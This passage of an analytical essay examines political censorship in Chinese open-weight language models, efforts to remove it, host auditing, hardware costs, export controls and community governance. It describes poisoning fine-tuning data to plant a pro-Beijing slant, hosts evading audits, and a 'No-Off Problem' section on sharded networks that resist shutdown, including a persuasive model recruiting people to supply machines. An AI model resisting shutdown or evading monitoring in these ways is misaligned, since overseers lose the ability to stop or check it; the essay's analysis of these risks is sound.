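China's 2023 rules for generative AI give developers reasons to censor at each of these places. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it opens to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. Companies must also ensure their training data is lawful, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

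The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the rules, and violators face penalties under older cybersecurity and data laws. During a 2025 campaign, the agency reported that the developer BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources and tightened its web crawling, and that other companies had improved their filters for political content.

These rules apply to services, but if a developer complies by training refusals into its weights, anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusals too. That may help explain why Beijing has tolerated open releases. Webster thinks officials are confident they can contain dissent at home, partly because the released weights already have some political restrictions built in.

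### What tests have found

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, individually blocked Wikipedia pages and posts that Chinese censors had deleted. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

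The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, dates from before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu accept that their comparison cannot prove the cause.

To find out what the weights alone contain, researchers have to run a downloaded copy. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, did this with DeepSeek's R1. They gathered 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. Because they kept only prompts that R1 censored, the set cannot show how often R1 censors political questions in general, but it does allow comparisons:

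- DeepSeek's V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13% of the same prompts.
- Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030, though the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter.
- R1 itself censored nearly all the prompts in Chinese translation but only 61% in Farsi.

In 97% of the English cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing, so a simple count of refusals would have missed most of the censorship. But R1 readily summarised and translated articles that Chinese censors had deleted, which suggests that its training had targeted direct questions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which it labels "Chinese government alignment", and uses 30 questions to measure the pattern's effect on the models' answers.

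In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the technology site iHLS. That December, CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of party talking points, roughly the same share as an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. Its answers agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

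CAISI is hardly neutral. The commerce secretary presented its DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In an August letter, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted two of the centre's leaders and that CAISI had been unable to publish some assessments. Its findings are still broadly consistent with those of the university researchers.

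Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on current models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing little else. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6, refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set in the foreign democracy. For four American models, the figures were 23% and 0%. Kimi helped plan a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the request named Chinese cities.

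The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion. Even when the request supported the government, refusals rose from 24% for expressing an opinion to 54% for organising. Censors of Chinese social media have long followed a similar pattern, tolerating some criticism while suppressing collective action. However, the researchers could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the hosts. When they compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, the difference between Chinese and American models was too uncertain to support a general conclusion.

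Chinese models also differ widely from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts making 50 uncontroversial claims and 50 factual claims critical of China, each worded four ways. The table shows the share of requests for which each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Open weights? | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
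|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 96% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 91% | 86% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Yes | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 70% | 83% |

Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts sent to Kimi K3 before the model could answer. Kimi wrote the requested post for only about a third of the rest, so the filter explains only part of the drop. GLM-5.2 barely changed, although Z.ai works under the same laws as DeepSeek. Z.ai may rely more on filters, since its own API blocked three questions to an earlier GLM model in the test on company reports. A community choosing a base model therefore can't infer from the developer's nationality what is in the weights, and has to test a downloaded copy, preferably in several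 languages.

### Pressure outside China

The American government also tries to influence models' answers, though mainly as a customer. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing its model if an agency cancels because the model did not meet these terms. Suppliers can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing information such as system prompts and test results, without handing over the weights.

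The order is much weaker than the Chinese rules because it does not require approval before release or forbid anyone outside the federal government to use a model that fails the test. Its supporters can fairly say that a government may choose what it buys. But neutrality is hard to define, and the order's main example of a dogma to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the president's opponents. A company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to retrain one model for all its customers than to keep a separate version for the government. A community that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the order, unless it depends on a host that does.

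Models may also follow foreign speech restrictions without anyone ordering them to. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which ran tests from Australia on ten models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested protest flyer about Donald Trump and King Charles but none about Xi or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. The tests made only five requests per leader, and two of the ten models refused nothing. Russia's main domestic models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, are especially reticent in Russian. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that both had very high refusal rates when people asked about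 political figures in that language.

### Perplexity's attempt to undo it

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity says on the model's page, *R1 1776*, that it aimed to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's reasoning ability. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. In an example from eWeek, both models were asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

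Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using human and AI judges. It also reported that the model matched R1 on standard tests. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* lists four of these, two on knowledge and reading and two on mathematics. Naseh and colleagues later confirmed the main result, finding that R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 prompts.

R1 1776's answers were less reliable than the original R1's, though. Naseh and colleagues found a way to get the original R1 to answer without retraining it, and compared 600 pairs of answers from the two models. One AI judge found the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers were promoting their own method and AI judges make mistakes.

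Critics also found that the old slant survived in Chinese. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) tested Perplexity's free version in early March. Its English answers were more nuanced than before, but in Chinese it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found a possible reason. Hosts often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 discussed Tiananmen Square when its weights had 16 bits each, but refused when they had 8. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Communist Party, and the 16-bit version refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full version but served customers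 the quantised one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April, so the critics in March may have been using the quantised model. Rounding the weights brought the refusals back, which suggests that the retraining had suppressed but not erased them.

Developers can also try to remove censorship by distilling a Chinese model into a new one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash for financial work and found that the new model did not inherit its censorship. But CTGT sells distilled models, and it tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but Rager and colleagues used different questions and got many political refusals from one of them. The China Media Project found that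 Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which an American company trained using R1, still said that Taiwan belonged to China.

Many hosts do not try to retrain a model to remove its censorship. The China Media Project found no sign that Nvidia had retrained the R1 model it offered to businesses, and Nvidia left any changes to its customers. The right to retrain a model is of little use to people who depend on a host with no reason to retrain it.

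### What retraining cannot put back

R1 was relatively easy to uncensor because the censored information was already in its weights. Naseh and colleagues got the unmodified model to answer 98% of the prompts it normally censored. Perplexity therefore mostly had to change which answers R1 would give.

A model whose training data left out an event has no suppressed knowledge of it to recover. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletion have removed many reports of protests from the Chinese internet, so a developer that relied on Chinese websites could unintentionally create such gaps. Rewarding a model for answering questions about a missing event would only teach it to guess more confidently.

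New text can fill a gap in a model's knowledge, but someone has to find the documents and train on enough of them for the model to learn the names, dates and connections. Perplexity's method could cover the 300 topics on its list and perhaps related ones, but not an event that nobody thought to include. With a fully open model, a community can search the training data for an event and see how much the model had to learn from. If the developer releases the weights but keeps the data secret, the community has to guess from the model's answers whether the model doesn't know about the event or has learned to refuse to discuss it.

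### Changing a community's model against its will

A community's own model is also vulnerable because retraining is easy. In a small experiment, Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the combined set. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* with a similar finding, in which Llama 2 gave the more pro-Beijing answer nearly 80% of the time after further training on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state.

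A government or company could therefore cheaply make a censored version of a community's model, and the usual ability tests would not reveal the censorship. Existing copies would stay the same. The danger is that people would use the censored version believing it was the original.

People who download the model can check it against the community's published checksum. The checksum should be a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, because nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same hash. If the file's hash matches the published one, the file is unchanged, even if it came from a stranger.

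An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash, so the community should sign the hash with a secret key as well as publishing it widely. The community also needs a separate hash for each quantised version, and should test each version before endorsing it, as R1 1776 shows. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the community released. It can't reveal a slant or backdoor that was already in that file, and it doesn't protect people who use the model through a host, because they never see the file.

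### Catching a host that serves a different model

A host can advertise the community's model and run a different one. Most research on this assumes that the host wants to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a host that sells access to a model with 70 billion parameters but runs one with 8 billion. An auditor has to catch the switch without accusing honest hosts, even when a dishonest host tries to avoid detection.

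Open weights let auditors run the genuine model and compare its answers with the host's. The answers will rarely match word for word, even when the host is honest, because models choose words partly at random and hosts use different system prompts and settings. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on a model's answers or style often fail against realistic substitutions, while many stronger methods need access that hosts do not give their customers.

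*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for hosts that switch models for only some requests. The test uses a reference copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. Different settings tend to shift a whole batch of answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual under any reasonable setting. The data include 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and from six substitute models. Earlier tests, when adjusted to accept the same range of honest settings, had no power to detect a host that switched models for 10% of 200 requests.

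A host that wants to censor could be even harder to catch, because it needs to change very few answers. If it altered one answer in a thousand, an auditor who sent 200 random questions would have only about an 18% chance of receiving an altered one. Auditors would do better to ask about subjects that a government or company is likely to want suppressed. They could use Liu and colleagues' method of changing only the country in a request, then put the same questions to the host, a rival host and a verified copy of the model. Researchers working on company reports discovered Moonshot's filter in essentially this way. Auditors would have to keep changing their questions, because a host that recognised the questions could send them to the genuine model.

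Hardware may eventually provide stronger proof. Some chips can sign a record of the software and files they have loaded, and a customer could compare that record with the community's published hash. The host would have to use such chips, and customers would have to trust the manufacturer. The record would also need to cover any filter or system prompt.

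## Running the model and switching it off

A community that distrusts every host can run its model on its own machines, but machines that can run the best open-weight models are hard to get. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability when its weights were released in July 2026, as 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*. Anyone may download it, but hardly anyone who does will own a computer that can run it.

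### The hardware for one copy of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot publishes nearly all of them at 4 bits (half a byte) each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory per card. The weights alone therefore need at least 18 cards.

A working system needs more H100s than this simple sum gives. Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, adds the memory for one user's conversation and arrives at 19. The real files are also larger than the sum assumes, because Moonshot stores some weights at higher precision. The chipmaker AMD (2026) gives their size as about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 20 H100s without any memory for conversations.

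The model does much less calculation than its size suggests. Its layers contain 896 small sub-networks called experts, but each token passes through only 16 of them plus a shared part, so processing a token uses about 104 billion weights. This saves computing time but not memory, because the next token may use different experts and the cards have to hold all of them.

Cloud companies usually rent out these cards singly or in groups of eight. The table shows set-ups that users or suppliers have documented for K3. The rental prices are those for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), except for the AMD cards, which use Dugan's July price.

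| Set-up | Total memory | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 AMD MI350X | 2.3 TB | $38 | $28,000 |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 2.3 TB | $87 | $63,000 |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 2.3 TB | $110 | $80,000 |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | 3.1 TB | $152 | $111,000 |

These prices are rough because measures of rent differ. In mid-October, the older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, so rents may fall further.

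Moonshot recommends at least 64 cards, which makes sense for a company with many customers. 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) puts the price of 64 B200s at 25.6 million yuan. 快刀青衣's *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026) gives a lower figure of about 17 million yuan and adds that the cards would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a home's wiring can supply.

A smaller set-up is worth the money only if enough people share it. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output. Dugan calculates that a heavy user might get through 50 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $750, so it would take about 40 such users to justify renting the AMD cards. (He works for DigitalOcean, which sells both options.) A cooperative with 2,000 members could afford to rent them at $14 a month per member, though members would have to wait their turn at busy times.

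The cost of running K3 depends heavily on the chip. A user who posted a deployment report on Hugging Face ran it on 16 H200s and got 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, and 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests. At that rate the cards would produce about 386 million tokens a month, at more than $200 per million. Total output was still rising at the highest load he tried, so a better-tuned system would do better. But the H200 has to convert K3's 4-bit numbers before it can calculate with them, while newer chips can use them directly. A community that can only get older chips may be able to run the model but find it far too expensive.

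Some enthusiasts avoid AI chips almost entirely. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, suggests keeping the weights in the ordinary memory of a second-hand two-processor server, with a graphics card to help. The machine must read about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token. Sixteen channels of the older memory used in such servers can deliver around 410 gigabytes a second, so the limit is about eight tokens a second, and real speeds will be lower. That is slow for one person and too slow for a public service, but it could keep a model running where nobody can buy AI chips.

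### What fits on a laptop

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 15.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. When the model runs on the owner's laptop, no outside provider can cut off her access or see what she asks.

Her small model is less capable, as the 23-point gap in Mozilla's comparison showed. Small models have less room to store facts, so they are more likely to invent an answer when the user has not supplied a document. They also make more mistakes per step, and these compound on long tasks. If a large model gets 99% of steps right and a small one 95%, then on a 50-step task where any error is fatal, the large model would succeed about 60% of the time and the small one about 8%. The difference may hardly matter for summarising a letter or translating a page.

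Shrinking a large model to fit the available hardware is usually a poor substitute for running it at full size. 凤凰网 reports that versions of DeepSeek V3 shrunk by hobbyists to fit on gaming cards gave bad answers and broke down after a few hundred words. K3 avoids some of this damage because Moonshot rounded the weights to 4 bits throughout that stage of training, which trained the model to work with them. But anyone who wants a smaller K3 has to round the weights below 4 bits.

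A community could also choose a model in between, such as GLM-5.2. It has about 753 billion weights and runs on eight H200s, which together rent for around $55 an hour.

### Who controls the machines

Moonshot still has some power over K3's hosts through the licence it posted on Hugging Face. A business that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have had combined revenue of more than $20 million in any twelve months. That covers every large cloud company. Small hosts and purely internal users need no agreement, so a cooperative would probably be free to run K3 for its members.

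Cloud companies can end a customer's rental, and governments can order them to, as the proposed bans on hosting Chinese models would. Owning the cards removes this danger but leaves the buyer dependent on the chipmaker. Chipmakers do face a little competition. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists both Nvidia and AMD cards, and 吕 reports that Moonshot also tested K3's programming skills on chips from a third supplier. But each type of chip needs its own software. The Hugging Face user first tried vLLM, but a bug filled his H200s' memory and he had to switch to a rival program.

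States control chips mainly through export licences. The US Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 aims to stop Chinese companies from renting, in other countries, the chips they can't import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units on the department's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each, across all the sites that operate as one system. A data centre could run many copies of K3 for Chinese customers and stay below it. The rule is much better suited to stopping large training runs and mass services than a small host.

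The same rule could hurt communities that have nothing to do with China. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the department fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption, so an American cloud company could open a data centre in a Brazilian city without a licence, while a cooperative there would have to wait for its supplier to get one. The rule also formally removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights, and American export controls now affect open models almost entirely through limits on hardware.

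It may also delay new models. EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not come out until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

### Checks on chips and customers

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would help the government find smuggled chips by requiring exported AI chips to have some mechanism for verifying their location. One option is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

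Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of pings. She argues that inspections have to be unannounced, since owners could otherwise hide evidence, and objects that the department would have a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a congressman said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could do the tracking.

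The act now has a good chance of becoming law. The chair of the Senate banking committee backed it and related bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 8 December the House had added it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

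A location check would not reveal which model a chip was running or switch the chip off. It would affect a community indirectly, by reducing the number of smuggled chips and the chance of running a large model in a country under embargo. A later law could require chips to stop working unless they received regular permission, which would be easier to add to firmware that already reports a chip's location.

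Identity checks on cloud customers have made less progress. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who train large models. Kryś and colleagues judged in July 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly. They worried that a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw anything unusual. The November rule also leads to identity checks, because an operator near the threshold has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. The rule poses little risk to a community renting eight cards.

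### Sharing one model between many homes

Volunteers who can't afford a server can pool their computers by dividing the model's layers between them, as in some decentralised training. A user's text passes through the machines in order, and the last machine produces a token. That token goes back to the first machine, because the next token depends on it.

This return trip limits the speed. For a typical model with 70 billion weights, the data passing between two machines for one token is only about 16 kilobytes, which a home connection can send in a millisecond or two. The delay comes from the distance between the machines and the number of them. K3's files would fill 65 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each hand-over took 30 milliseconds, one token would take almost two seconds and a 500-token answer more than 16 minutes. The 16 H200s would produce the same answer in half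 a minute.

Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, showed that the method works for smaller models. Long reports that it reached up to six tokens per second, about reading speed, on a model with 70 billion weights. Petals also let users train adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves for one user without changing the shared layers. A community could use adapters to settle some disagreements, since members who wanted different behaviour could get it without changing the model for everyone.

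Engineers can reduce the delay. A small model on the user's computer can guess the next few tokens, and the network can check all the guesses in a single trip. The network can also serve dozens of people at once, with each machine working on a different person's token, which makes it better suited to overnight jobs than to conversation. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, contributors ran whole copies of a model with 32 billion weights instead of splitting it between them. That removes the delay between homes but limits the network to models that fit on each contributor's hardware. Kryś and colleagues noted that Prime Intellect was also working on decentralised inference as a service.

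When a model's layers are split across strangers' computers, users have to trust the people who run them. Whoever runs the first layers can usually reconstruct what the user typed, and the operator of any machine in the chain can alter the results it passes on. Spot checks can catch some tampering, but they don't protect privacy.

### Models that nobody can copy

Petals ran models whose weights were already public. Long proposes a network that would train its own model and never let anyone have all of it. He doubts that companies will keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and wrote in 2024 that the practice "is unsustainable and will not continue". Two years later, companies are still doing it. But K3's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which suggests he was right about the pressure to earn money.

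In Long's scheme, the network divides the model into shards and gives copies of each shard to several participants. People who contribute computing power during training earn credentials in proportion to their work. Querying the finished model requires credentials, which holders can sell. Someone who did 1% of the training could use her share of the model's capacity or sell it to a company.

The credentials have value only while the network is the only place to run the model. Long accepts that a single data centre can run a model more cheaply than scattered machines can. Anyone who assembled the full weights could therefore open a cheaper service, customers would leave, and the credentials would become worthless. Contributors who foresaw this would not join. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable copy take any participant or group more computing power than training the model from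 scratch, so that a thief would do better to train a new one.

Long did not explain how to achieve this, and simple sharding falls far short. Suppose a model has 65 shards and every newcomer receives one at random. An attacker who kept leaving and rejoining would collect all 65 after about 310 attempts on average. At a dollar an attempt, the attacker would spend a few hundred dollars to obtain a model that cost millions.

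The network could defend itself by regularly scrambling the shards in a coordinated way that left the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fitted together. An attacker would then need a copy of every shard at the same moment. If the attacker controls a fraction p of the machines, and the network keeps r copies of each of S shards on machines chosen at random, the chance of holding a full set is:

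(1 − (1 − p)^r)^S

With 65 shards and three copies of each, an attacker who controls half the machines has about a one in 6,000 chance of getting the whole model. With ten copies, the chance is 94%. Each extra copy makes theft easier, but the network needs spares because volunteers come and go, and because losing every copy of a single shard would make the rest useless. With three copies, a government might destroy the model in an afternoon if it could find the three machines that hold one shard. Frequent scrambling would also make old backups worthless unless their owners kept a way to unscramble them.

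Even perfect secrecy would not stop someone with credentials from distilling the model. The copy would be imperfect, but it might be good enough to take away customers.

The business case is also uncertain. A network that is slower and more expensive than a data centre has to offer a better model than the free ones, but decentralised training runs are still thousands of times smaller than those of the leading companies. Long expects payment to attract the missing computers, but the payment depends on a model that the network cannot train without those computers.

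An unextractable model is not an open-weight model, even if thousands of people own it and its data and code are public. Members cannot take a copy and leave, so they lose the strongest protection that open weights give a minority. Outsiders cannot run a private copy to look for censorship, the way researchers did with DeepSeek's R1. A small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor and are hard to find in a large corpus, so public data and training methods would not remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour altogether, although Long argues they would.

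His argument about misuse is better. Nobody can strip the safeguards from a model they can't copy, so anyone who wanted to change it would need the network's consent. A community that worries more about misuse than about its own leaders might reasonably prefer this arrangement.

### The no-off problem

The same arrangement could make a dangerous model very hard to stop. A company can switch off its servers on the orders of a few people. In Long's network, the model keeps running as long as the machines still online together hold every shard, and no one has the authority to disconnect them all. Long, whose company builds such networks, calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal.

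Paying contributors makes the model harder to switch off. Suppose the network earns $100,000 a day and divides it equally among 1,000 machines, so that each earns $100. If the owners of 600 machines leave because they think the model is dangerous, and demand holds steady, the other 400 machines earn $250 each. Each departure therefore increases the reward for staying or joining. Long points out that a shutdown requires existing contributors to give up their income and newcomers to refuse it, all within a short time. A sufficiently persuasive model might also recruit people to supply more machines, perhaps because someone had trained it to influence people. It could do this without being conscious or having goals of its own.

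Bitcoin shows how well a paid network can survive. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the network lost about half of its computing power, then recovered within the year as owners moved their machines abroad and others bought new ones. But every Bitcoin machine can do the same job, whereas a sharded model would have a harder time recovering if the lost machines held every copy of one shard.

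Long describes an emergency measure that a government could use against a network that relies on deposits and occasional checks to keep contributors honest. The government could join a training run many times over and deliberately submit bad updates. If the network checked one update in 50 and took $2,500 for each bad one it caught, submitting 10,000 bad updates would cost about $500,000, which a state could easily afford. Robust averaging might weaken the attack, but a determined attacker would still have a real chance of ruining the model.

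This would no longer work if engineers found a way to verify every update with little extra computation. Long thinks the only option left might then be physical, such as cutting communication links. The checks that protected the network from cheats and saboteurs would also protect a dangerous model from the authorities. For now, no method can prove that a contributor did the work on a large model correctly without a lot of extra computation.

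This emergency brake has two weaknesses. Anyone with enough money can pull it, including a rival company that wants to destroy a harmless model. It also works only during training. Bad updates can't damage a finished model, so an attacker would have to corrupt the data passing between machines while they answered questions. The network could respond by sending those questions through other machines.

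Kryś and colleagues also take the problem seriously and know of no clear solution. They add that it is even harder with AI agents, which act for long periods without supervision. But they focus more on hardware. They think publishing a powerful model's weights does not by itself spread its abilities widely, because running it at scale still requires specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres that governments can find. They suggest that export controls could also cover the equipment that links chips within a server and the speed of the chips' memory. A fully decentralised network might remove this way for governments to intervene. They take no side on whether decentralised AI is desirable, and they think governments may not need to act if it stays well behind the leading models.

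The figures for K3 support the case for hardware controls, at least for now. A useful public service needs at least eight of the newest cards, and a network of gaming computers would produce only one token every two seconds. An authority that controlled the supply of cards and could inspect data centres would limit such a model to slow or hidden machines. Hardware controls offer much less protection against small models, since millions of people already own a suitable laptop. If developers can one day fit K3's abilities into 30 billion weights, anyone with such a laptop could run them without a network, a host or an export licence.

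## How a community decides, and how it can be captured

A community that has data, chips and places to run its model still needs a way to decide on the training data, the abilities to aim for, the rules of behaviour, the release date, who may use the model's name, and whether to build a successor. Some of these choices are easier to correct than others. If members regret a rule of behaviour, they can fine-tune the model again for a modest sum, but a poor choice of data may waste a whole pretraining run. Nobody can reverse a release, while a decision not to publish can be revisited later, so it makes sense to require more than a bare majority before publishing weights.

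The name matters because anyone can copy the weights. A trademark lets a community object when someone sells an altered copy as the original. Passwords also matter, because whoever controls the model's Hugging Face page and the key that signs the official files can issue an "official" version that the members never approved.

### Volunteers and their sponsors

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 language-model projects on four continents, and sorts the projects into five forms. In three of these, the project is run by a single company, a single research institute, or several institutes that share a grant. In the other two, volunteers do much of the work and either a nonprofit or a company sponsors them. Even in the volunteer projects, a small core group kept control of the most important decisions.

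The company Hugging Face sponsored BigScience. The project began when an administrator of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, invited the company to stress-test it. Hugging Face sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations, then opened the project to anyone, and the volunteers split into working groups on data, modelling and other subjects. The French state subsidised the computing. Most of Hugging Face's employees took part, and between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full time. Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say. Only the company dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, so the volunteers would have had no way to start a training run if they had fallen out with it.

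A developer from the research collective EleutherAI told the interviewers that BigScience's reliance on committees was "not a great way to govern a research project". Committees took a lot of time and tended to end in compromise rather than agreement. This is one person's criticism, and that person's organisation prefers central control. BigScience also did finish BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. But a project that needs months to agree on a model will struggle to keep up with companies that release several a year.

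EleutherAI, a nonprofit, governs its projects in different ways. Its core team makes the decisions about two widely used software libraries, one for training models and one for testing them, because a careless change could break the work of thousands of users. Volunteers can organise other projects on its chat server, and the staff sometimes ask a person who suggests an idea to lead it. EleutherAI relies on partners for large computers, including national supercomputing centres and the chipmakers Intel and AMD. A volunteer who disagrees with the core team can copy the libraries and change them, but this doesn't give her access to the partners' computers.

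The Polish foundation SpeakLeash divides power in much the same way. Its founders make the critical decisions about training its Bielik models, while volunteers build tools, collect text and judge answers. They gave more than 60,000 responses to surveys on toxic language. Its chat server has about 100 active members and more than 3,500 passive ones, so even a well-run community may hear from only a few of its members.

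The interviewers found little open collaboration at the fine-tuning stage, where developers set most of a model's behaviour. Safety hardly came up in the interviews either. So although the projects show that volunteers can build datasets, software and tests together, they provide much less evidence that a community can agree on what its model should refuse to do. The interviewers also spoke to only one or two people per project, so the study reflects the organisers' views of these arrangements more than those of ordinary volunteers.

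### Public bodies, a nonprofit laboratory and a federation

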